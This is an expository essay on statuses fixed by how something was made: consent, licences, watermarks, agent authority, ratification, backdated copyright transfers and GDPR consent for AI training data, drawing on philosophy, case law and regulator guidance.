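# Status fixed at creation: consent, licences, watermarks, authority and logs in AI systems

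## Properties that depend on origin

Some properties of a thing depend on how it came about, not on what it contains. A stolen bicycle, for example, is physically the same as it was before the theft. Such a property is an origin-dependent status, and many safeguards around artificial intelligence (AI) rely on one. Under data protection law, it can matter whether a person agreed before a company used their data, and under copyright law, whether a developer obtained its copy of a book lawfully. Other rules depend on whether a machine produced a text, whether a piece of software had permission when it acted, or whether a log entry dates from the event it describes. When something was wrong at the start, people often try to fix it by changing a description, such as by adding a consent form, buying a licence or attaching a notice. How far such repairs can work is a question for both law and engineering.

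Two identical files can differ in legal status because of where they came from. Suppose two companies hold identical copies of a portrait photograph. One received its copy from the sitter, who agreed to its use, and the other collected it from a website without asking. The first company may be free to use the photograph where the second is not. Similarly, if a secretary and a language model each produce a file containing the sentence "The meeting starts at nine.", a law on AI-generated content may require a notice on the model's sentence but not on the secretary's. No program can tell the files in either pair apart by reading only their bits, because the bits are the same.

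The creation event, such as the collection of the photograph or the generation of the sentence, decides the status. A label is a statement about that status, and it can be true, false, missing or changed. Relabeling changes the label on an existing thing. Remaking produces a replacement through a new creation event, as when the second company finds the sitter, obtains consent and takes a new portrait. If a status depends on the creation event, relabeling cannot change it, because editing a description does not alter the past. Remaking can give the replacement a different status because it adds a new event. The law has apparent exceptions, such as ratification, in which a principal later approves an unauthorized act.

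### Skala on the colour of bits

Matthew Skala explained the problem to computer scientists in a 2004 essay, *What Colour are your bits?*. The title comes from the game Paranoia, in which every object has a colour-coded security level and players may not touch anything above their clearance. In the essay, "colour" means any property of bits that depends on where they came from.

A friend of Skala's made an MP3 of John Cage's silent composition *4′33″* by running another piece of music through a software synthesizer for four minutes and thirty-three seconds with the volume at zero. Compressing a string of zeros would have produced an identical file. As an elaborate joke, the friend maintained that only his version was a recording of the work, because Cage's rules prescribe how the performer must make the silence. In a legal example, the US Naval Observatory published sunrise and sunset times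 with a notice that they were not suitable for use in court. Nobody doubted the times, but a litigant still needed an expert witness to supply them.

Skala concludes from such cases that legal status is not a function of a file's bits. A function gives one output for each input, so if status were a function of the bits, identical files would always have the same status, and they do not. Engineers therefore cannot compute the status from the file. They usually attach a tag to the file instead, but a tag is just more bits, which somebody can later remove.

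The essay argued against Monolith, a scheme for getting round copyright. Monolith combined a copyrighted file A with a public file B by the exclusive-or operation, written ⊕, which outputs 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they agree. The result, C = A ⊕ B, looks like noise and supposedly carried no copyright. But C ⊕ B = A, so anyone with C and the public file could recover the original. Skala answers that C keeps the status of material derived from A, even if a random number generator could have produced the same string. Some programmers objected that the owner of A would then own everything, since for any file X there is a file, A ⊕ X, that turns A into X. The objection fails because X derives from A only if somebody actually made it from A, and the possibility of doing so is not enough.

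Skala argues from examples, without statutes or judgments, so the essay is better evidence of how lawyers think than of what any particular law requires. Skala also notes a limit to the essay's thesis. Whether a virus has infected a file is a fact about the bits, so the same string is either always infected or always clean. Technicians still rely on origin and start the machine from write-protected installation disks, because the virus may have infected the tools they would use to check. They use origin as a proxy for content, and a good enough inspection could replace it. But no inspection of a photograph, film or digital, can show whether the people in it agreed to be photographed.

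### Forged paintings and exact copies

Philosophers of art met the same problem earlier. Nelson Goodman, in *Arte y autenticidad*, the Spanish translation of a chapter from his 1968 book *Languages of Art*, defines a forgery as an object falsely claimed to have the history of production that an original must have. No later alteration can therefore make a forged painting authentic. Even if a restorer corrects the pigments and improves the brushwork of a forged Rembrandt, Rembrandt still did not paint it. Authenticity does not depend on quality either. Goodman allows that Rembrandt's copy of a Lastman painting might be better than the original.

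Whether a print is an original depends on how it was made, not on how good it looks. An impression taken from Rembrandt's own plate is an original, even if the plate is badly worn and Rembrandt took no part in the printing. A photographic reproduction of an earlier impression is not an original, even if it looks much better.

Goodman calls painting autographic, meaning that even the most exact duplicate does not count as genuine. Literature and music are allographic. Any correctly spelled copy of Gray's *Elegy* is the poem as much as any other copy, and nobody can forge it. The difference arises because painting has no equivalent of an alphabet, which lets readers check every property that matters to a text's identity without knowing who produced the copy.

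The origin of a computer file can matter even though the file is written in an alphabet of two characters. Its spelling determines only whether it is a copy of the *Elegy*, not whether Gray wrote the poem or whether that copy came from a licensed edition. Those facts depend on history, and Goodman himself accepts that there are forged manuscripts and symphonies falsely attributed to Haydn.

Jerrold Levinson, Flint Schier and Gregory Currie went further in their criticism, arguing that history matters to the identity of every work, including texts (Terrone 2018, *Appearance and History*). Schier's example comes from a Jorge Luis Borges story in which Pierre Menard, a French author, tries to write a text that matches *Don Quixote* word for word. Schier thought Menard's book would be a new work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics*, Goodman thought it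 would be another copy of the original.

Terrone makes this dispute much less contentious by using a distinction from David Davies. An e-instance of a work has the perceptible properties that matter for appreciating it, while a p-instance has the right connection to the work's history. Menard's book would be a perfect e-instance of Cervantes' novel without being a p-instance of it. The same distinction applies to files under a rule. Someone who wants to read a novel needs only an accurate copy, but a judge deciding whether a developer acquired the novel lawfully needs to know where the developer's copy came from. In *Authenticity*, Goodman recommends asking "Authentic what?" when someone asks "Is it authentic?"

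### Status, label and evidence

People arguing about origin often confuse a thing's status, its label, and the evidence for its status. The status depends on what happened and on the rule that makes that event matter. The label is someone's statement of the status, and the evidence is whatever would persuade a third party that the statement is true.

A true label can lack evidence. If Skala's friend names his file "4′33″, performed" and is right about Cage's rules, the label is true, but nothing in the file supports it. He could not prove it without a witness or a saved synthesizer session. Similarly, a photographer whose sitter agreed by word of mouth could not prove that consent without a witness or some record.

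A label with plenty of evidence behind it can also be false. The Michigan art dealer Eric Ian Hornak Spoutz, who was arrested for fraud in 2016, sold forgeries of Willem de Kooning, Franz Kline and Joan Mitchell. *When a Piece of Paper Is Worth Millions* (Journal of Cultural Heritage Crime, 2021) reports that he invented several aliases and forged paperwork to give the paintings a history, so a buyer who asked for documents would have received them. He also donated works to museums to pass as a respected collector. *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* (Irvin, 2007) notes that a forger can also manipulate the provenance of a work that somebody else made innocently.

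Distinguishing consent from its evidence and its label makes it easier to see what a repair achieves. Finding a lost consent form restores the evidence and correcting a caption restores the label, but neither changes whether the sitter agreed.

### Binding and inference

Evidence of origin can be added at creation or gathered in a later investigation. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace large language models, their data and their output, calls these provenance binding and provenance inference. In binding, the owner embeds or attaches verifiable evidence when creating the thing or serving it to users. Examples are a watermark, which is a hidden signal in a text, image or sound, and a manifest, which is a signed record attached to a file. In inference, there is no such evidence, so an investigator extracts features from the thing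 itself and compares them with those of candidate sources. Liu and colleagues describe the conclusions of inference as "generally probabilistic rather than cryptographically guaranteed". This contrast is clearer for signed records than for watermarks, since a watermark detector usually reports a statistical score too.

Binding often uses a cryptographic hash, a short string, commonly 256 bits long, that a program computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit gives a completely different one. With a sound method, nobody can in practice find two different files that share a hash. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether a file has changed since someone recorded its hash. It cannot distinguish the two portraits, because their hashes are equal.

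A signer uses a secret key to compute a digital signature for a file, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly those bits, but it does not show that a signed statement is true. If Spoutz had digitally signed his invented histories, the signatures would have been valid. A signature on the portrait alone also does not show which company had consent, because the second company can copy the signature along with the image and it will still be valid. To show which company had consent, the signed record has to identify the company and the permission as well as the picture.

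Art historians work with the same two kinds of evidence. Goodman writes that a complete and dependable record of a painting since it left the artist's hands can settle who painted it. Without one, experts compare the painting with works they have already accepted or rejected, and they make mistakes. In the 1930s Han van Meegeren painted fake Vermeers that deceived most of the best-qualified experts, and the fraud came out only when he confessed. Goodman explains that each fake the experts accepted joined the set of known Vermeers and so shifted the standard for judging the next one. A detector of machine-written text could go wrong in a similar way if its samples of human writing include machine text that nobody noticed.

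Inferring origin can also lead to a mistake about probability, which Skala describes for random numbers. A test can show that a random generator would very rarely produce a certain file, but this is different from the probability that the file came from a random generator. Skala refuses to speak of the second probability, since the file either came from one or did not. Most statisticians would be less strict, but they would need to know how common each source is. For example, if a detector flags 90% of machine-written texts and 5% of human ones, and one text in ten comes from a machine, then out of 1,000 texts it flags 90 of the 100 machine-written ones and 45 of the 900 human ones. A third of the texts it flags are therefore human-written. For the sentence about the meeting, the detector must give the secretary's file and the model's file the same verdict, so any definite verdict is wrong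 about one of them.

### Models and agents

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many text watermarks influence which token is picked.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, which training sets by repeated correction. A program gives the model an example, measures how badly the model predicted it, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and goes on to the next example. Image models learn from pictures in a similar way. The finished weights combine the effects of all the examples, and no entry records who supplied each one or on what terms. If the second company trains a model on its portrait and then deletes the file, the weights don't change.

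Outsiders who want to know whether a developer used a particular dataset therefore often have to infer it, for instance by checking whether the model predicts the dataset's texts suspiciously well. Liu and colleagues caution that training on a similar dataset can mislead such tests, and that further training can dilute the traces.

An AI agent is a model that can act through other software. It receives a goal, chooses a step such as sending an email or running a command, reads the result and chooses the next step. Whether an agent has authority for an act depends on the act's origin. Authority is permission from someone entitled to give it, and it covers a particular act at a particular time. An agent might send exactly the same command to delete a folder on Monday and again on Tuesday. If the owner withdrew permission on Monday night, the agent had authority only for the first command.

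## Whether a later act can change an earlier status

The argument that relabeling cannot repair a defect of origin has three premises:

1. The rule's condition concerns a past event.
2. Nobody can change a past event.
3. Relabeling changes only a present description.

Relabeling a file later cannot satisfy a condition that had to be met earlier. Suppose a rule lets a company use a portrait only if the sitter agreed before the company collected it. The company collected the portrait on 1 March without asking, and in June an employee adds "used with consent" to the file. The company still may not use the portrait, because the sitter had not agreed when the company collected it.

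If the argument's premises are true, its conclusion must be true, because an unmet condition about a past event could later be met in only two ways. Either the event changes, or somebody supplies another event of the required kind. Premise 2 rules out a change to the event. Premise 3 rules out a substitute, because an edited caption is not a collection with consent, whereas a new portrait session would be. Premise 2 is the hardest to deny, so most exceptions come from rules for which premise 1 or premise 3 is false.

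### Rules about history and rules about the present

Premise 1 is true of only some rules. Robert Nozick drew the relevant distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), writing about the just distribution of goods. Under an end-state principle, whether a distribution is just depends on its structure at one moment, so your having ten and my having five is exactly as just as the reverse. Under a historical principle, it depends on how people came to hold what they have. Nozick gives the example of people in prison for murder. Nobody could judge whether their small share of goods is fair without knowing what they did.

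Legal rules differ in the same way, sometimes by only a few words. Suppose a company collects a portrait and the subject signs a consent form later, in June. Under the rule "A company must hold a signed consent form for every portrait it stores", the company complies from June, because the rule concerns what it holds now. The June form is too late if the rule is "A company must obtain consent before it collects a portrait". The argument doesn't apply to the first rule, because premise 1 is false of it.

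Nozick's own theory is historical. People are entitled to what they acquired justly or received in a just transfer from someone entitled to it. Such a theory needs a way to deal with past theft and fraud, so Nozick includes a principle of rectification. It calls for using the known facts about past injustices to estimate what would have happened without them, then adjusting present holdings to fit the estimate. If a thief's grandson now lives on a stolen farm, rectification might give the farm to the original owner's grandchildren. The theft would still have happened, and it would be the reason for the transfer.

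Nozick admits that such estimates are difficult. He suggests that a society that doesn't know the history might use a rough rule of thumb, such as benefiting its worst-off group, whose members are more likely than others to descend from victims of serious injustice. That rule depends only on present holdings, so even a historical theory may need an end-state rule once the records are gone.

### Declarations that reach backwards

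Premise 3 fails when a label creates the status it describes. The philosopher John Searle called such utterances declarations. An employer who tells someone "You're fired" makes it true by saying it. Likewise, a student has no grade until someone with the power to award one does so.

Most declarations take effect at once, but Hansson Wahlberg (2025), in *Is there Backward Generation in the Institutional Realm?*, describes many that take effect from an earlier date. A Swedish professor who marks an assignment late can enter the grade under the date when the student completed the work. The student's right to further state financial support depends on when the student passed. Hansson Wahlberg's own letters of appointment at Lund University always give a first working day earlier than the date of the letter.

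In the best-known case, the cyclist Lance Armstrong was the declared winner of the 2000 Tour de France until 2012, when he lost the title for doping. *The puzzle of the changing past*, by Barlassina and Del Prete (2014), argues that a statement such as "Armstrong won the Tour de France in 2000" used to be true and no longer is. Since the truth of such a statement depends on how the past is, they conclude that the past has changed. If that is right, premise 2 is false.

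Other philosophers resist this conclusion. Iacona (2016), in *On the puzzle of the changing past*, accepts that truths about the past depend on the past but denies that the Armstrong story is exactly as Barlassina and Del Prete tell it. Geddes (2023), in *Resolving the puzzle of the changing past*, argues that a different account of the word "won" explains the case. Torrengo, in *Nunc pro tunc. The Problem of Retroactive Enactments*, takes the puzzle more seriously, warning that anyone who thinks institutional facts are real seems driven to say that institutions can create "a past that has never been present".

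Hansson Wahlberg's answer uses an idea from Peter Geach. When a child outgrows her mother, the mother becomes shorter than her child, but nothing has happened to the mother. Geach called this a mere Cambridge change. In the same way, a backdated grade makes a description true of the student at the earlier date without changing anything about the student then. The full theory assumes that past, present and future are equally real, which many philosophers reject. On this theory, it was already true in 2000 that Armstrong was not the official winner, though nobody could know it.

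A retroactive declaration changes which description applies to a past period, and often what people may do afterwards, but not what anyone did or could do at the time. The 2012 decision to strip Lance Armstrong of his Tour de France titles did not change how fast he rode in 2000. A champion who later loses a title may already have spent the prize money. A student cannot use a grade to get financial support until the professor awards it, even if the grade is backdated.

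Premise 2 therefore still holds for events such as riding, copying or asking. Backdating works for grades because universities go by a grade's official date and the professor has the power to set it. A student who edits the transcript at home changes only a label. The company that captions its portrait "used with consent" also changes only a label, because only the sitter could give that consent.

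### Three reasons why a status may be fixed

A later act may be unable to repair a status because the past cannot change, because information has been lost, or because a rule bars late repairs. These obstacles need different responses.

A later law cannot change the fact that a company collected a portrait on 1 March without asking the sitter. A parliament could still pass an act that treats every portrait collected that day as collected with consent. The courts would apply it, and the company would then be free to use the portrait.

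Lost information is a separate problem because it can affect something whose origin was sound. If the sitter gave only spoken consent and every witness has died, no later act can restore the proof. Lawmakers can require records in advance and decide who loses when evidence is missing.

A rule-maker may also refuse to let a later act fix an earlier fault, even when allowing it would be easy, so that people ask first. Suppose permission costs €100 and one unauthorized user in five gets caught. If those who are caught can buy permission late for the same €100, taking without asking costs only €20 on average. Late permission would have to cost more than €500 before asking first became cheaper. The rule-maker can also make taking without asking more expensive by refusing late permission altogether and leaving the user to face a lawsuit.

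Only this refusal is a policy choice. A legislature could end it by amending the rule, but no amendment could make it true that the sitter was asked on 1 March, or restore a forgotten conversation. Lawmakers have made this kind of choice in the law of agency, which allows some late repairs and refuses others.

### Ratification

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. The American Law Institute, a US body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes a summary of agency law. Section 2.01 of its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) makes actual authority depend on what the agent reasonably believes about the principal's wishes "at the time of taking action". Under that definition, approval given on Friday cannot create actual authority for an act done the previous Monday.

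Under the American Law Institute's section 4.01, a principal can nevertheless ratify an earlier act by affirming it, and the act then has effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". The "as if" means that the act has the usual consequences of permission even though the agent did not have permission on Monday. Premise 1 is therefore false here, since either authority at the time or a proper later approval is enough. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules for international contracts, uses nearly the same wording.

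Under section 4.03, the approval counts only if the person who acted was an agent or claimed to be one. Section 4.04 requires that the principal existed at the time of the act and has legal capacity when ratifying. *Ratification*, by DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, adds that principals must know all the material facts and make clear which act they approve. They must also accept the whole transaction, including any lies the agent told to obtain it. *4.7 Ratification*, the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction for the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision".

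In *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case, a man hurt in a car accident hired a lawyer, who settled the claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client then obtained $25,000 from a state bar fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that by keeping this money he had ratified the settlement. DeMott reports that the court refused to accept this without further investigation, because nothing in the fund's paperwork told the client that accepting the money would have that effect.

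The condition in section 4.03 excludes many people who might want to use ratification. The American Law Institute describes a case in which a firm called AC Referral sent an unlawful advertising text message. The recipient sued five other companies, arguing that they had ratified it, and lost because AC Referral had neither been their agent nor purported to be. The company that collected the portrait was likewise acting for itself, so the sitter cannot ratify the collection, though she may forgive it or permit future use.

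Retroactive approval can be unfair to the other party, which DeMott explains by comparing it to a financial option. Suppose that on Monday an agent without authority agrees to buy 100 tonnes of wheat at €200 a tonne. If the price is €230 by Friday, the principal ratifies the deal and gains €3,000. If the price has fallen to €170, the principal declines to ratify. The seller may meanwhile have turned down other buyers.

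Section 4.05 reduces this advantage by making some ratifications come too late. Ratification is too late once the seller has withdrawn, once circumstances have changed so much that holding the seller to the bargain would be inequitable, or once a deadline that fixes somebody's rights has passed. Section 4.02 protects outsiders. If an unauthorized agent sells a painting to Ann on Monday and the owner sells it to Ben on Tuesday, the owner cannot take it from Ben by ratifying Monday's sale on Wednesday. A Guam statute, *18 GCA § 20210*, likewise bars anyone from validating an unauthorized act retroactively to the prejudice of third persons without their consent.

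Legal systems differ on how the wheat seller can avoid being bound by a later ratification. DeMott explains that in English law the seller cannot escape by withdrawing on Wednesday, because Friday's ratification takes effect from before the withdrawal. Under the US Restatement, the same withdrawal frees the seller. UNIDROIT lets the seller refuse to be bound before ratification, but only if the seller neither knew nor ought to have known that the agent lacked authority. In Germany the seller can demand an answer from the principal, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal. None of these rules can change the past, so the differences between them can only come from policy.

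### A backdated copyright transfer

The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, gave later acts much less effect under US copyright law in *Davis v. Blige* (2007). Sharice Davis claimed that two songs on Mary J. Blige's 2001 album *No More Drama* copied songs Davis had written in 1998 with Bruce Chambliss. The album credited other writers, including Chambliss's son, Bruce Miller.

Davis sued, and Chambliss was due to give evidence in June 2004. According to the defendants, he signed two documents the day before, transferring his share of the songs to Miller for one dollar each. The documents were to take effect from the day he created the songs. If they had that effect, Miller had been a co-owner from the start. A co-owner cannot infringe the copyright and may allow others to use the work, so Davis's case would have failed against both Miller and the record companies.

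The trial judge accepted the documents, relying on earlier decisions that a retroactive licence could cure past infringement. Idzik's *No More Drama?* traces those decisions. The Second Circuit disagreed and sent the case back. It noted that the licences in the earlier cases came from settlements, and held that a copyright licence or assignment "can only act prospectively".

The court's main reason was that Davis had owned the right to sue since the infringement happened, so Chambliss could not give it away, just as he could not have sold her half of the copyright. The judges also worried that if papers signed later could undo an infringement, nobody could be sure who had infringed at any given date, and each new retroactive owner could issue retroactive licences. Finally, an infringer could escape a large claim by paying whichever co-owner asked the least.

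A good deal of money depended on the result. With only a co-owner's rights against Miller, Davis could have asked for a share of his profits. With an infringement claim, she could also sue the record companies and choose statutory damages, which a court sets within limits in the Copyright Act without requiring proof of her losses.

The defendants also argued that the 2004 documents ratified an oral deal from 1998 or 1999. The judges rejected this because a transfer of copyright must be in writing, so the oral deal had transferred nothing when it was made. They left open whether a real oral deal might have given Miller a non-exclusive licence, which needs no writing. Witnesses proving in 2004 that Chambliss gave permission in 1998 would be giving late evidence of a licence that already existed, whereas the backdated transfer tried to create rights retroactively.

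### Releases and retroactive licences

In a release, an owner gives up claims over something that has already happened. Suppose the sole owner of a song releases a record company in 2004 from all claims over an album first sold in 2001. The owner can no longer sue over the copies sold so far, but a copy sold in 2005 still infringes. An ordinary licence granted in 2004 would make the 2005 sale lawful but leave the company liable for the earlier ones, so parties who want to cover both past and future sales sign a release and a licence.

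A retroactive licence is supposed to make the 2001 sales lawful from the start. In the Second Circuit's words, it would "erase the unauthorized use from history", whereas a release concedes that the use was unauthorized. The difference hardly matters when a sole owner settles with an infringer, but it matters greatly to someone like Davis. The judges said Chambliss could call the settlement whatever he liked, but he could release only his own claims, not Davis's.

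The holding is therefore wider than most of the reasons for it. It covers all copyright licences, but the judges were chiefly protecting a co-owner who had not agreed. Their deterrence argument is also weaker for a sole owner, who can refuse a low settlement. They acknowledged that the Copyright Act does not address retroactive transfers. The copyright scholar William Patry criticized the decision and stressed that the Act allows an owner to transfer rights "by any means of conveyance" (Patry 2007). That phrase does not settle whether a transfer can be backdated. The judges based the rule against backdating on their view of fairness and incentives, and Congress could change the rule. Other courts have ruled similarly on later purchases. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), for example, buying a book did not excuse an earlier pirated copy.

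### Stolen goods and good-faith buyers

Chambliss's difficulty is an example of the old property law principle that nobody can transfer a better title than they have. If a thief sells a bicycle to an honest buyer, neither that buyer nor the next one owns it, even if every sale came with a genuine receipt.

Section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states enact for themselves, contains the principle and two important exceptions. In the Maine Legislature's version, *Power to transfer; good faith purchase of goods; "entrusting"*, the first exception covers sellers with voidable title, which the original owner can cancel. A swindler who buys a bicycle with a cheque that bounces gets this kind of title, because the owner did mean to sell. If an honest buyer pays the swindler before the owner cancels the title, that buyer gets good title. The second exception covers owners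 who leave goods with a dealer. If a shop that repairs and sells bicycles sells one that a customer brought in for repair, an ordinary buyer receives the customer's rights in it.

Neither exception repairs the original wrong. The swindler still obtained the bicycle by fraud, and the owner can still seek compensation from the swindler. The honest buyer owns the bicycle because of a new event, the purchase, which gives the buyer good title by law. Lawmakers had to decide which of two innocent people should bear the loss, and they chose the one who handed over the goods. A buyer who knows about the fraud is not protected.

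Good faith does not protect a recipient in every field. In *Davis v. Blige*, the Second Circuit noted that one copyright co-owner cannot transfer another's share without her written consent, even to someone who does not know she exists.

### Five things a later act can do

Later acts fall into five kinds: those that change only the label, change permission from then on, waive a claim, count as retroactive under a rule, or remake the thing itself.

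Maria owns a bicycle. On Monday her nephew Tom hires it out to a tourist until Sunday for €70. He claims to act for her but doesn't have her permission, and she has never done anything to suggest that he did. Her insurer covers a hire only if she approved it before the bicycle left her house. She finds out on Thursday, and five things might happen next.

If Tom writes "approved by Maria, Monday" in the hire book, he changes only the label. If Maria tells the tourist to carry on riding, she gives permission from Thursday. If she asks for the bicycle back but releases any claim for its use so far, she waives that claim. If she ratifies the hire with full knowledge of the facts, agency law treats it as authorized from Monday, and she can collect the €70. If the tourist returns the bicycle on Thursday evening and Maria hires it out herself on Friday morning, she remakes the hire.

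| Later act | Was Tuesday's ride authorized? | Is Friday's ride authorized? | Can Maria claim for unauthorized use on Tuesday? | Is Friday's ride insured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing only the label | No | No | Yes | No |
| Permission from now on | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Waiving a claim | No | No | No | No |
| Deemed retroactive by a rule | Treated as authorized | Yes | No | Not on the policy's wording |
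| Remaking | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

New permission and remaking differ in the insurance column. Both make Friday's ride lawful, but the insurer's condition concerns the start of the hire, and only a new hire has a new start. Retraining an AI model is a form of remaking. Endorsement in computer security, where someone entitled to do so decides to treat untrusted data as trusted, is closer to new permission, which applies only from then on.

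Ratification gives Maria most of what she wants because it settles matters between her and the tourist. It may still leave her uninsured, since the insurer can argue that she had not approved anything when the bicycle left on Monday. A retroactive rule has to be checked against each person it might affect, as Davis's case against the record companies also showed.

Maria can also combine these acts. If she releases her claim for the first four days and starts a new hire on Friday, the tourist owes nothing for the early rides and has insurance for the later ones. But if the tourist crashed on Wednesday, that ride is still uninsured.

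## Consent to the use of personal data in training

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person. Collecting a photograph, storing it and training a model on it all count as "processing", and each needs a lawful basis before it begins. Consent is one of six lawful bases, which also include carrying out a contract with the person, obeying a legal duty and pursuing a "legitimate interest".

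Because each operation needs a basis, the creation event that matters for consent can come after the data is collected. A company can collect a photograph lawfully in March and still break the law by training on it in May. It can also collect the photograph without permission for training and get that permission before training starts.

### What makes consent valid

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection regulators. Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain the four conditions for valid consent. A person must give it freely, for a specific purpose, with the necessary information and by an unambiguous action. If any condition is missing, the consent is invalid, according to the EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short summary for organisations.

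People consent freely only if they can refuse without penalty. One of the EDPB's examples is a photo-editing app that won't work unless its users turn on location tracking and agree to targeted advertising. Editing photographs requires neither, so their consent is not freely given. Employers can rarely rely on consent from their staff, because few employees feel able to say no.

For consent to be informed, people must know at least who wants the data, which data, for what purpose, and that they can withdraw consent. If other organisations want to rely on the same consent, the request must name them too. A dataset dealer therefore cannot pass its customers' consent on to an AI developer not named in the request. Consent also requires an unambiguous action, such as ticking a box or saying yes on the phone, so staying silent, leaving a pre-ticked box alone or scrolling down a page does not count.

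Some defects in consent become apparent only after it is given. In another of the EDPB's examples, a lifestyle app asks for access to the phone's motion sensor, which it does not need to work. A user consents, later withdraws her consent, and finds that the app now works only partly. The EDPB concludes that her consent was never valid, because refusing carried a penalty from the start. The company must delete all the movement data it collected this way.

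The company also has to prove that people consented. The EDPB suggests keeping details of the online session in which someone agreed and a copy of the information they were shown. Pointing out that the website is correctly set up is not enough.

### Hosting photographs and training on them

Suppose Lena uploads her holiday photographs to a hosting site and ticks a box allowing the site to store them and show them to her friends. Two years later, the site's owners decide to use them to train an image model. The EDPB discusses a similar case, in which a cable TV network collects data on its subscribers' viewing habits, with their consent, to recommend films. When the network later wants to let other companies use the data for targeted advertising, it needs new consent, because advertising is a new purpose.

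The EDPB calls the gradual widening of purposes "function creep". Lena weighed the risks of hosting, which she could end by deleting a photograph. When she ticked the box, nobody asked her to weigh the risk that a model trained on her photographs might produce pictures that resemble her, even after she deleted the originals.

A vaguer request at the start would not have avoided the site's problem. The EDPB says that purposes such as "improving users' experience" or "future research" are usually not specific enough without more detail. The site also could not have used one box for both hosting and training, since people must be free to accept one purpose and refuse another. For example, the EDPB rejects consent obtained by a retailer through a single request covering both marketing emails and sharing customers' details with other companies in its group.

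The site can still ask Lena for her consent now. If she agrees on 1 April to training, the site can train in May on a photograph she uploaded in March, because her consent came before the training.

### Six ways for consent to apply over time

*Consent verification monitoring* (Robol, Breaux and colleagues, 2022) describes software that checks each collection and use of data against a record of what the person agreed to. The software can block a request in advance or search a log for violations afterwards. Its rules are written in description logic, a restricted form of logic in which a program can always work out whether one statement follows from others. Each consent covers a type of data and a role, such as advertiser, which stands for a purpose.

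In their model, consent and withdrawal can each be retroactive or non-retroactive. Non-retroactive consent covers only data collected from then on, while retroactive consent also covers older data. A non-retroactive withdrawal bars the use of newly collected data but leaves earlier data usable. A retroactive withdrawal ends all further use.

Let *c* be the date on which a company collects an item, *a* the date on which it uses the item, *g* the date on which the person grants consent and *w* the date on which she withdraws it. An item cannot be used before it has been collected, so *a* ≥ *c*. The rules are then:

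- Non-retroactive consent permits a use if *c* ≥ *g*.
- Retroactive consent permits a use if *a* ≥ *g*.
- Non-retroactive withdrawal adds the condition *c* < *w*.
- Retroactive withdrawal adds the condition *a* < *w*.

Each of the two kinds of consent can be followed by either kind of withdrawal or by none, which makes six scenarios. The table applies them to Lena's photographs.

| Her consent on 1 April covers | Her withdrawal on 1 June ends | Collected 1 March, used 15 May | Collected 1 March, used 15 July | Collected 1 May, used 15 July | Collected 1 July, used 15 July |
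|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs only | Nothing (she does not withdraw) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New photographs only | Use of later photographs | No | No | Yes | No |
| New photographs only | All further use | No | No | No | No |
| Old and new photographs | Nothing (she does not withdraw) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old and new photographs | Use of later photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
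| Old and new photographs | All further use | Yes | No | No | No |

None of the six scenarios permits any use before 1 April. "Retroactive" consent in this model covers older photographs but not earlier uses of them, so it is like Maria's permission on Thursday rather than ratification.

### Withdrawal under the GDPR

Robol and colleagues match the GDPR to the table's second row, in which a company may keep using the photographs it collected while the consent lasted. The EDPB takes a stricter view. Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent does not affect the lawfulness of earlier processing, but this does not by itself allow the company to keep using the data.

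According to the EDPB, when someone withdraws consent, the company must stop the processing that relied on it and delete the data unless another lawful basis justifies keeping them. If the site trained a model on Lena's photograph in May and she withdraws consent in June, that training remains lawful, but using the photograph to train a second model in July would not be. Whether the site must also do something about the first model depends on what can be removed from a trained model.

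Lena's withdrawal therefore ends all further use, as in the third and sixth rows. The sixth is closer to the GDPR, because the site may ask her in April for permission to train on photographs she uploaded in March. Robol and colleagues write in one passage that the GDPR permits retroactive consent, but in another that it doesn't address it. The sixth row also assumes that the site collected the March photographs lawfully. If the site had copied them from Lena's private account, her agreement in April could permit their use from then on, but the copying would remain unlawful.

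### Switching to another legal basis

The EDPB requires a company to settle on a lawful basis before it collects personal data and to tell people which one it is. The company cannot switch to legitimate interests afterwards because there is a problem with the consent. For example, if the site's lawyers discover that its consent box for training was invalid because it was already ticked, the site cannot keep the model by recording "legitimate interests" as the basis for the training instead.

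The EDPB's main reason is fairness. Someone who is asked for consent will expect a refusal to count. The regulators write that it would be "fundamentally unfair" to ask for consent while actually relying on another lawful basis. The proposed change is also relabeling, since the site would alter only its own records of a finished training run.

The ban is not absolute. In the same guidelines, the EDPB says a company cannot "silently migrate" to another basis after a withdrawal and must notify people of any change, which suggests an announced change is sometimes possible. The GDPR's article on erasure likewise requires deletion after a withdrawal only if there is no other legal ground for the processing. The clearest case is a company that had two purposes from the start. If Lena pays for her hosting, the site can keep her billing address under the contract after she withdraws consent to training.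 The guidelines are also only the regulators' interpretation of the GDPR, and a court could disagree.

### Training on the basis of legitimate interests

A company that relies on legitimate interests from the start does not need consent. Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest of the company or someone else, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh it. The company has to identify the interest, show that it needs the data, and weigh the effects on those people, who have a right to object. For health data and other sensitive categories, the company also needs an exception, such as explicit consent.

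Two hosting sites could train identical models on identical photographs, but only one of them lawfully. That site might have announced in advance that it was relying on legitimate interests, and handled objections properly, while the other relied on a pre-ticked box for consent. Nothing in the files or the models would show which site had acted lawfully.

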